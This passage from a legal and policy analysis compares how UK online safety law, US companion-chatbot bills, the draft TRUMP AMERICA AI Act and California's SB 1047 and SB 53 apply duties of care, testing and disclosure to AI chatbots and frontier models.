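The Act's definitions left out a large group of AI products. Content is user-generated only if a user generates, uploads or shares it and another user may encounter it. A bot can count as a user, but not if the service's provider controls it. So when a girl asks a chatbot on its maker's website how to live on 400 calories a day, there is no second user and no user-generated content. If someone posted the chatbot's answer on a forum popular with teenagers, the forum would probably have to keep children from seeing it.

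Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that searches the live web counts as a search service, so it has duties under the Act. This distinction is odd, since dangerous dieting advice is no safer when it comes from the model's training instead of a web search. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) attributed the gap to "certain technicalities" in how the services operate. The gap matters more now that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

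A single overarching duty would not have closed this gap by itself. Woods and Perrin also had social networks in mind, and Parliament would still have had to define which companies owed the duty. The Online Safety Act Network recommends defining services by what they can do, because definitions based on today's types of service quickly go out of date.

Ministers came under pressure to act when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images, including child sexual abuse material. Ofcom could investigate the social network X, where Grok was available, because X is a user-to-user service. The law firm JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* notes that Ofcom could not investigate xAI. On 16 February 2026 the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the illegal-content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be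 fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026).

### The 2026 power and its limits

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, gave ministers the power to impose the duties by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, including services based abroad if they have links with the UK. Ministers can apply the existing duties to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content, vary them for different kinds of AI service, and exempt some services altogether. They can also give Ofcom the power to write codes and impose fines.

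The UK government said it had not finished consulting on which measures would work and did not want to wait for another bill. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected that a power letting ministers rewrite an Act of Parliament was too broad. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, expected chatbots to need their own rules because the existing ones were written for social media and search. He also thought laws that set objectives for companies would last longer than detailed ones.

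The power is narrower because ministers can use it only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for priority offences, and the duties it lists do not include the children's duties. Encouraging suicide is a crime, so regulations could require a provider to stop its chatbot from doing that. Advice on extreme dieting is usually legal, so the new power would still not protect the girl who asked about 400 calories.

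Ministers can also restrict children's access to online services or particular features under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in April, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The consultation on using this power covered minimum ages and time limits for chatbots. The government has since decided to ban social media for under-16s, with the first regulations due before the end of 2026, according to DCMS's *New rules to protect children online* (2026). Such a ban applies however carefully a company has designed its service, so it is as much a substitute for a duty of care as an addition to it.

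The government does not appear to have laid regulations extending the illegal-content duties to chatbots by early December 2026. If it lays no draft before 31 December, it must give Parliament a progress report by that date.

### What the British model depends on

The duties work best for harms that are already familiar. Parliament could list child sexual abuse and terrorism because the criminal law had long defined them and platforms already had experience looking for them. A provider that finds a new kind of harmful content on its service must tell Ofcom, but this duty applies only after the discovery, so it is little help with a harm that has never occurred.

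The list of priority offences touches on catastrophic risk at one point, because it includes terrorism offences. Regulations under the 2026 power could therefore require a chatbot provider to assess how likely terrorists are to use its service to prepare a chemical attack, and to take proportionate measures against that use. This duty would cover deliberate misuse by criminals, but it would not obviously cover accidents or unintended damage caused by a model.

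The duty-of-care model also needs a regulator that can identify which measures work. Ofcom could draw on years of experience with moderation and age checks. The equivalent measures for dangerous AI capabilities are newer, and developers disagree about some of them. If a frontier AI law copied the British timetable, the duty would not start until the regulator had written the first code. If it also copied the safe harbour, a developer could rely on a code that was out of date. An 18-month revision is slow for social media, and leading AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

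Finally, the duties assume a service with users. An assessment starts with the user base, and many measures, such as moderating posts and blocking accounts, require the provider to have some control over how people use its product. A developer loses much of that control once it publishes a model for anyone to download. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside its own laboratory is not offering an internet service, so neither the 2023 Act nor the 2026 power would apply to it.

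## Duties for companion chatbots

The Online Safety Act did not cover most chatbots because Parliament wrote it for services where people encounter one another's content. American legislators have mostly dealt with chatbots in separate laws. Many of these focus on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold sustained, human-like social or emotional conversations. Some of the laws and bills ban a product or a behaviour for minors, some require specific steps, some give parents controls, and a few impose a general duty of care.

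Suppose a 15-year-old boy talks to a companion character for three hours most nights. He has stopped seeing his friends, and one night he tells the character that he sees no point in being alive. The company's duties to him depend heavily on the kind of law that applies.

### Bans

Under the GUARD Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a company whose age check shows that a user is under 18 would have to "prohibit the minor from accessing or using any AI companion". This wording comes from the copy of the bill in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a much larger draft that Senator Blackburn released in March 2026.

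To comply, a company would have to make everyone who uses any of its chatbots open an account and prove their age with an identity document or another reliable method, not just a typed birth date. A child could still use an ordinary chatbot for homework, with a reminder every 30 minutes that it is an AI system. The ban depends on what a chatbot was designed for, so a company could argue that its general assistant is not a companion, even if a child confides in it every night.

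California's AB 1064 would have prohibited operators from offering a child any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might end up barring minors from these products entirely. His worry was realistic, because people can coax almost any language model into harmful replies and developers know it, so few chatbots would have met the bill's standard. A duty of reasonable care is easier to meet, since a company that takes sensible precautions complies even if its chatbot sometimes fails.

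### Prescribed steps

California's SB 243 allows minors to use companion chatbots but imposes duties on operators. Each operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring at-risk users to crisis services. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI and remind them "at least every three hours" to take a break. For these users, operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. New York's law similarly requires a suicide protocol and regular notices that the companion is not human.

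These duties are easy to understand and fairly easy to check, since an official can test the reminder by keeping a conversation going for three hours. But they give the boy about one reminder a night and a crisis line number, and they do not cover a character that urges him to keep talking instead of seeing his friends.

States have added to these laws since the summer. Colorado passed a Chatbot Safety Act, which the consultancy ML Strategies described in August 2026 as the first state law to regulate chatbots specifically to protect minors. SB 243 already protected minors, but it covers adult users too. On 10 September Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills, 13 in all according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). The set includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive'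 social media*). Such limits would do more than a reminder to reduce the boy's three hours a night.

### Parental controls

The CHATBOT Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved alongside KOSA on 5 August 2026, relies mainly on parents. It would require parental consent before a minor opens an account, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). Companies would have to offer family accounts that let parents oversee their children's activity, limit their time, and turn off push notifications and reward features. The strongest safety settings would be the default for minors. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and alert the parents of any who are "connected to a family account".

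If a teenage boy in danger has a family account, an alert would tell his parents that night, which a reminder to take a break would not do. If he gave a false age when he signed up, the company might not know to seek his parents' consent. Alerts also rely on parents to help, and some teenagers confide in a chatbot because of how their parents treat them.

A companion bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep memories of children's conversations. Committee members disagreed about how much the bill should leave to parents. Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose longer retention, because a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions is more useful for learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. An Illinois bill, *SB3368*, would also require parental consent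 before minors use companion chatbots.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues that parents should not have to bear the burden of unsafe product design. It reports that nearly 30% of American teenagers use AI chatbots daily and that one in five seek mental health advice from them. Parents cannot supervise that many conversations, and they have no say in how a company trains its chatbot to respond. Parental controls work best for choices on which sensible families differ, such as time limits, but they are a poor substitute for a chatbot that responds well to a suicidal user.

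### General duties of care

The *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for campaigning about extreme risks from AI. It would require developers and operators of chatbots open to minors to "exercise the degree of care necessary to protect minors" from a list of harms, evaluate a chatbot's safety before deploying it, and refrain from exploiting a minor's emotional state to increase engagement.

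Of the four approaches, this would best address the boy's isolation. A company would have to consider whether a character that pleads with lonely teenagers not to log off is exploiting them, even though no legislator had thought to ban the behaviour. It would also be harder for the company to know when it had done enough, because the model bill treats its detailed standards as a minimum and does not accept compliance with industry norms as sufficient proof of care. The bill thus puts the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* into statute, which is the opposite of the British safe harbour.

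### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Blackburn's draft applies KOSA's duty to AI more directly than any of these. She published an outline in December 2025 and the draft itself in March 2026. It runs to nearly 300 pages and combines her own proposals with other senators' bills. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, she told a Senate hearing that the president had asked her to draft "just a guideline as to where we start". In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm Manatt judged the draft unlikely to advance in its current form but expected many of its provisions to return in narrower bills.

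Title I would require every chatbot developer to "exercise reasonable care in the design, development, and operation" of the chatbot to prevent and mitigate harms to its users. As in KOSA, the duty covers only harms that were reasonably foreseeable and that the product contributed to. The Federal Trade Commission would write rules on minimum safeguards, and the commission and state attorneys general would enforce the duty. The enforcement clause refers to a "covered platform", a KOSA term that Title I neither defines nor uses anywhere else.

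The chatbot duty is much broader than KOSA's. It protects users of any age, contains no list of harms, and applies to the whole chatbot, not only features that increase use. Title I also lacks KOSA's protections for deliberate searches and for users' viewpoints. It would cover the boy's isolation without proof of compulsive use, as well as a pensioner's loss of her savings after following a chatbot's investment advice. The definition of a chatbot excludes tools that can respond only on a narrow topic but includes general assistants, so leading developers would owe the duty to hundreds of millions of people.

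Senator Marsha Blackburn took a different approach to catastrophic risk in both versions, and she changed that approach between them. The table compares her office's outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, with the March text.

| Subject | December 2025 outline | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care for harm to users | AI developers; regular risk assessments; FTC rules | Chatbot developers; FTC rules; no risk assessments |
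| Catastrophic-risk protocols | Large frontier developers must write and implement them | Dropped |
| Reporting on frontier models | Public transparency reports; regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security | Dropped |
| State laws on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | Overridden | No equivalent provision in the frontier title |
| Government testing | Compulsory Energy Department programme | Compulsory Energy Department programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day |

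Section 4 of the outline, which contained the protocols and reports, resembled California's SB 53. It required developers to have and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the summary set no level of care for the plan. Title VI of the March text dropped these requirements and kept only the testing programme, which had been a separate section of the outline.

Title VI applies to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must take part in the programme and hand over whatever the energy secretary needs to run it, which may include code, training data and the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training). Testers would look for risks such as loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and threats to critical infrastructure. No one may release an advanced system without complying. The title covers developers that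 start a training run even if they never sell the model, so it would apply to some laboratories that the British Act leaves out.

Title VI does not require a model to pass the tests. The developer receives a report on the risks and recommended safety measures, but the title neither obliges it to adopt them nor lets the secretary refuse a release. If the tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer could publish it the next day without breaching Title VI, as long as it had taken part and supplied the materials. A developer that skipped the tests would owe at least $1 million a day, even if its model were harmless.

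### Why the draft uses two instruments

The text's origins partly explain the split. Roll Call traced the testing programme to an earlier bill of Hawley's, and KOSA and the GUARD Act were also copied in almost whole. Copying existing bills is a quick way to write 300 pages, so the split is weak evidence that anyone considered a duty of care for catastrophic risk and rejected it. The change between the two versions is slightly better evidence, because Blackburn's staff rewrote both parts and moved the frontier part from plans and reports to testing without adding a standard of care.

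Title I would also have been hard to extend as it stood. It covers harm to a chatbot's users, but most victims of a chemical attack would never have used the chatbot that helped the attacker. Foreseeability is another problem. KOSA's sponsors had years of evidence about what feeds and notifications do to teenagers, whereas the Energy Department's programme exists partly to collect data "on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". In terms of Hand's formula, the government would first try to estimate P, the probability of harm. Within 360 days the secretary would then have to recommend permanent standards to Congress, possibly including licences. On this reading, testing comes before a standard of care and could lead to one.

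The draft does apply reasonable care to frontier models in one place, Title VII, which copies a bill from Richard Durbin and Hawley. That title would let people sue a developer whose careless design caused them injury, financial loss or psychological harm, with separate rules for deployers. The right to sue is not limited to users, so the family of someone killed in the attack could apparently sue. But they could do so only after the deaths, when the damages might far exceed what the company could pay. Before any injury, the draft protects chatbot users with a standard of care and everyone else only with compulsory testing.

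Blackburn's office also presented the two parts as serving different groups. Its March announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed the chatbot duty under "Protecting Children", although the duty would benefit adults equally. It listed the testing programme under "Protecting Communities", along with data centres' electricity costs. The White House made a similar distinction two days later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the White House's legislative framework would let states keep applying general child-protection laws to AI but would stop them from regulating AI development.

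### The argument for separate laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to address AI and children's online safety separately. In *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*, it argues that the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is an online safety bill and does not belong in a national AI framework. ITIF supports some of the bill's provisions, such as parental controls and transparency about recommendation systems, but thinks that bundling them with unrelated proposals hinders proper debate.

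ITIF also considers KOSA's duty of care vague, possibly unconstitutional, and likely to make services remove helpful material on suicide or eating disorders. Because the chatbot duty repeats KOSA's wording, ITIF expects legal costs to take money that developers could have spent on safety features. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. ITIF predicts that smaller services facing two duties of care without that protection might close, start charging, or restrict controversial speech.

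It objects to the companion ban because some teenagers use these products to practise social skills or for emotional support. It also warns that American firms would stop developing companions suited to children and leave the market to foreign competitors. The second point is weaker because the ban covers anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the United States. Foreign firms may be harder to punish, but they would have no legal advantage in the American market.

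Splitting the draft into separate bills would not solve most of what ITIF dislikes. A vague duty would be just as vague in its own bill, and ITIF's complaint about the chatbot duty would apply equally to a stand-alone chatbot law. ITIF's best argument for splitting the draft concerns debate, since a senator who supports KOSA but opposes the copyright provisions can cast only one vote on the package. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), for instance, concentrates on copyright and on the instruction that the Energy Department develop options that could include nationalising AI, neither of which concerns children online.

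Blackburn (2026) replied to this kind of criticism on 27 April in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that companies selling plane tickets, coffee pots or restaurant meals already owe their customers a duty of care, and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. She also defended the package as a coalition. Its supporters included record companies, bereaved parents and groups concerned with AI safety, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, and a narrower bill might not have attracted them all.

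The claim about an exception goes too far. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes families who have already sued chatbot companies for negligence and defective design, and no statute exempts those companies from ordinary negligence law. Her examples also involve more than one kind of law. A coffee pot maker mostly has to take reasonable care, but the government certifies aircraft designs and approves new medicines before the public uses them. If anything, the comparison supports different legal instruments for different risks, perhaps including one for frontier models that is stricter than Title VI.

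The draft would also have let rules vary by state. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) that the draft preserves generally applicable state laws and lets states protect children more strictly.

Congress has since handled child safety and frontier AI separately, but it has kept the duty of care, which ITIF wanted dropped. KOSA and the chatbot bills have gone through the Commerce Committee on their own. According to Stan, John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have led separate talks on frontier AI. Cruz has said the talks are about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Law360 reported that Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants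 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) used "duty of care" for the commerce secretary's proposed power to request proof of precautions. That power would transfer the duty from child safety to frontier AI more directly than anything in Blackburn's draft, because it would set a standard of care for catastrophic risk before any harm occurs.

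## From reasonable assurance to reasonable care: California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a standard of care for catastrophic risk in 2024, two years before US senators began negotiating one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 that February, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of it by early September. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

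### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a computing cost of more than $10 million. The 10²⁶ threshold was about ten times the computing used to train any model that existed in June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations each year, but the dollar amounts would only follow inflation.

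A critical harm was one that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of it, caused or "materially enabled". The bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving at least gross negligence
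- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill set no numerical threshold for mass casualties. It also excluded harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier draft had excluded harms from any "publicly accessible" information, which might have exempted a developer whose model designed a weapon from information in obscure virology papers that only a specialist could use.

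Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated hackers. It had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions, tests and conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney General access to the full one.

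More duties applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to replicate its tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release or use the model. Unlike the British Act, these rules would have covered a model that a company used only to write its own software.

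From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement for the Attorney General. Developers would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. The House's KIDS Act would also require annual audits of platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service, but those auditors would mostly describe a platform's safeguards and its handling of complaints. SB 1047's auditors would have had the much harder job of judging whether a developer was taking reasonable care.

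### How the standard changed

Under the April 2024 draft of SB 1047, a developer was exempt from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would have no such capability, or that the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms.

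Developers would have had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a company finds out what a model can do by training and testing it. The Assembly committee agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption in June. It also rewrote the protocol requirement so that a developer would have to give reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

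Reasonable assurance is an auditing term. An accountant who signs off a company's books gives reasonable assurance that they contain no major errors, meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty. Opponents often said the bill required much more. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* discusses the common claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would end in catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". By then, the California Legislature's June 2024 draft had ruled out that reading by stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

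In August Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care throughout the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and no one can foresee every harm. Many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill and thought most of the changes improved it, but he considered a few to be compromises that weakened its protections.

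To see what the substitution changed, suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model, and its specialists test whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. They use every published method and two of their own, and find no sign that it could. But they know that the tests are immature, and that an outsider might bring out an ability they missed by prompting the model differently or cheaply retraining it.

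Under reasonable assurance, the company would have to show that its tests and safeguards justified confidence in the model. Gaps in the science would count against it, even if no competitor could have done better. Under reasonable care, it would have to show that it acted as a reasonable developer would have, so those gaps would count against it only if such a developer would have closed them or held the model back. The two standards would give nearly the same answer if testing methods were good. They differ when nobody knows how to test for a danger, as was often the case in 2024.

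Reasonable care can require a company to hold a model back, so the final standard was not necessarily lenient. Suppose waiting three months for better tests would cost the company $300 million in revenue, and the catastrophe it fears would cost $1 trillion. If the delay lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand, it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, and under Hand's formula the company should wait. If the delay lowered it by one in ten thousand, it would prevent only $100 million, and the company could go ahead. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let a court choose confidently between those two probabilities.

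The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care was moderate. The June version already required only reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk, which gave developers considerable latitude. The final bill also kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban did not mention care. An Attorney General could have argued that releasing a model whose dangers nobody can measure poses an unreasonable risk, however diligent the developer had been.

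Less noticed edits between June and August probably mattered as much. The June bill banned models that posed an unreasonable risk that they "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and the final version changed this wording to "will cause or materially enable". The August amendments also removed the threat of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. News coverage did not always reflect how much the bill had changed. Ghaffary (2024) reported that it required companies "to make sure their technology doesn’t cause major harm", which is stricter than either standard.

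### What the bill added to negligence law

Supporters argued that the final bill restated a duty developers already had. Calvin called reasonable care the most common standard in existing tort liability, which includes negligence. The bill's wording gives him some support, because it required the protocol to describe precautions that would satisfy "the developer’s duty to take reasonable care", as though the duty already existed.

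The reasonable care standard was familiar, but SB 1047 added obligations that negligence law does not impose, most clearly on documentation. Under negligence law alone, if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon and the victims' families sued, their lawyers would have to reconstruct the company's testing from whatever files had survived. SB 1047 would have required the company to write its protocol before training began and keep its test records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. A court could then have compared what the company did with what it had said it would do.

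A developer might respond by promising very little. The bill dealt with this in its list of factors for judging reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models
- the quality and rigour of the developer's work in investigating, documenting and managing the risks

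A company with a thin protocol that it followed perfectly would do well on the second factor and badly on the others. The third is close to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. None of the four factors includes the cost of a precaution, which is one side of Hand's formula. A court would presumably have considered cost anyway, because it is part of what "reasonable" means, but the list emphasizes the developer's procedures over weighing cost against expected harm.

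The bill would also have let the Attorney General sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million, or 2% of the smallest amount of damage that counted as a critical harm. A developer would have had more to fear from damages, or from an order stopping a release. Victims would have kept their existing claims, because the bill's duties added to those under other laws.

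Some smaller provisions also went beyond negligence. A developer could not use contracts to pass liability under the bill to its customers, and could not punish employees who warned the Attorney General of an unreasonable risk. So the supporters were right about the standard of care, but a company that already took reasonable care would still have had much new work to do.

### The clause beside the Kids Online Safety Act's

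SB 1047 and KOSA both use the phrase "reasonable care" but apply it to different things. The table compares SB 1047's final text with KOSA's 2025 text.

| Part of the duty | Kids Online Safety Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Creating and implementing "any design feature" | Producing, using or releasing a covered model, including its copies and modified versions |
| Harm | Seven listed harms to minors | Four kinds of critical harm, the last open-ended |
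| Causal link | The feature is "a contributing factor" | The model causes or "materially" enables the harm |
| Foreseeability | A reasonable and prudent person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm | No separate test; the developer must assess the model, and the risk must be unreasonable |
| Information left out | Content that minors deliberately seek | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere |

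A platform can usually comply with KOSA by changing one feature, such as autoplay, and leaving the rest alone. SB 1047 instead treated the whole model, and whatever other people might make from it, as the source of risk.

KOSA covers common harms that happen to one child at a time, whereas SB 1047's critical harms were rare by definition. If a chatbot had helped a man poison a family of four, the deaths would almost certainly not have counted as a critical harm, and only ordinary negligence or product liability law would have applied. SB 1047's list was more open-ended than KOSA's closed one, though, because its fourth item would have covered unforeseen catastrophes if they were severe enough.

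On causation, SB 1047 was the narrower of the two. If a chemist who already knows how to make a nerve agent uses a model to tidy up his notes, the model might contribute to the attack, but it would not materially enable it. Calvin explained that the August amendments were meant to follow ordinary tort law on this point. The original developer would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

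KOSA's duty covers only foreseeable harms. SB 1047 had no such limit and required developers to look for dangers. A developer that never tested whether its model could help with weapons could not have defended itself by saying it had no evidence of danger. In this respect, the bill was closer to the British Act, which requires risk assessments, than to KOSA.

The last row, on information left out, shows most clearly why lawmakers could not simply copy KOSA's clause into a frontier AI law. KOSA's exception for content that minors request suits a teenager looking things up, but someone who wants a chatbot's help to make a weapon will specifically request the instructions. The same exception in a frontier law would exclude the deliberate misuse that SB 1047 mainly aimed to prevent.

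### The developers and the veto

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known developers to take a position, disagreed about the bill. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous to us", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Wiener said he would also support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and California had a responsibility to lead in the meantime.

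In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" performed by a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not rest his decision on OpenAI's argument, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted. He also agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

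He was right that size is an imperfect measure. A model trained only on virus genomes might cost $1 million and be more useful to a bioterrorist than a general chatbot that cost a hundred times as much. The Assembly committee had also admitted that models above the threshold might turn out to be completely harmless. The state agency could have adjusted the number of operations, but not the $100 million minimum. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and computing prices then halved, a new model of the same size and capability would cost $50 million to train and fall outside the bill. The committee acknowledged that fixing this might take another statute.

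But these are reasons to cover more models or adjust the threshold, and only weak reasons to leave the largest models without any such rule, as the veto did. Newsom also did not discuss a practical advantage of using size. When training starts, nobody knows exactly what a general-purpose model will be able to do, but the developer knows how much computing it has bought, so a law that applies before training needs a trigger of that kind. Newsom wanted regulators to evaluate a system's actual risks, and the bill required developers of covered models to do that before release. To evaluate every model's risks without a threshold, the state would have had to require testing from anyone who trained a model, including students. A second trigger for specialised models, based for example on whether the training data included data on dangerous pathogens, would have addressed his worry better.

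The point about basic functions is weaker. A start-up that built a recipe app on a large model would have had no duties under the bill. The duties fell on the model's developer, which had to take only as much care as the risk of critical harm called for, though it would have had to pay for the audits and paperwork even if the model was harmless. The setting where a model is used is also a poor guide to catastrophic misuse. Whether a system handles medical records or makes lending decisions matters a great deal for privacy and discrimination, but a person looking for help with a weapon would probably use the ordinary public chatbot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that if developers can build dangerous systems and the law restricts only how people use them, nobody can enforce those restrictions.

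Wiener responded that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. This is hard to reconcile with his side's argument that the bill mostly restated existing law, because the veto left negligence law unchanged. His complaint makes better sense as a defence of the bill's new parts: the protocol, the audits, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and a public official's power to go to court.

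Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and he recruited academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models. Their group was to draft a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a duty of reasonable care.

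## Disclosure and audits in place of a standard of care

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The vetoed bill might have required a court to decide whether a developer had taken enough care, whereas under SB 53 a court mostly has to decide whether the developer published a safety framework, followed it and reported serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. A bill in the US House would bring back a judgment about the risk itself, but only for the largest companies.

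### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom recruited a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and took no side on any bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it recommended that developers publish more about their models' risks and their own safety practices, and that outsiders be able to check this information. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

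One argument for disclosure draws on the history of tobacco, whose makers concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more about their products than outsiders do, so it makes sense to have them disclose what they know before anyone writes detailed rules. But disclosure only reveals what a company has found, so a developer that runs few tests has little to disclose.

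Wiener's new bill was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. Earlier versions included independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. To meet opponents' concerns, Wiener dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee noted that the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

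The bill also went against the group's advice by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The group had cautioned against tests based on company size because small firms can build powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations made the same objection, which is fair. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 largely because it relied on the size of models, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and adds the revenue test.

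### What counts as a violation

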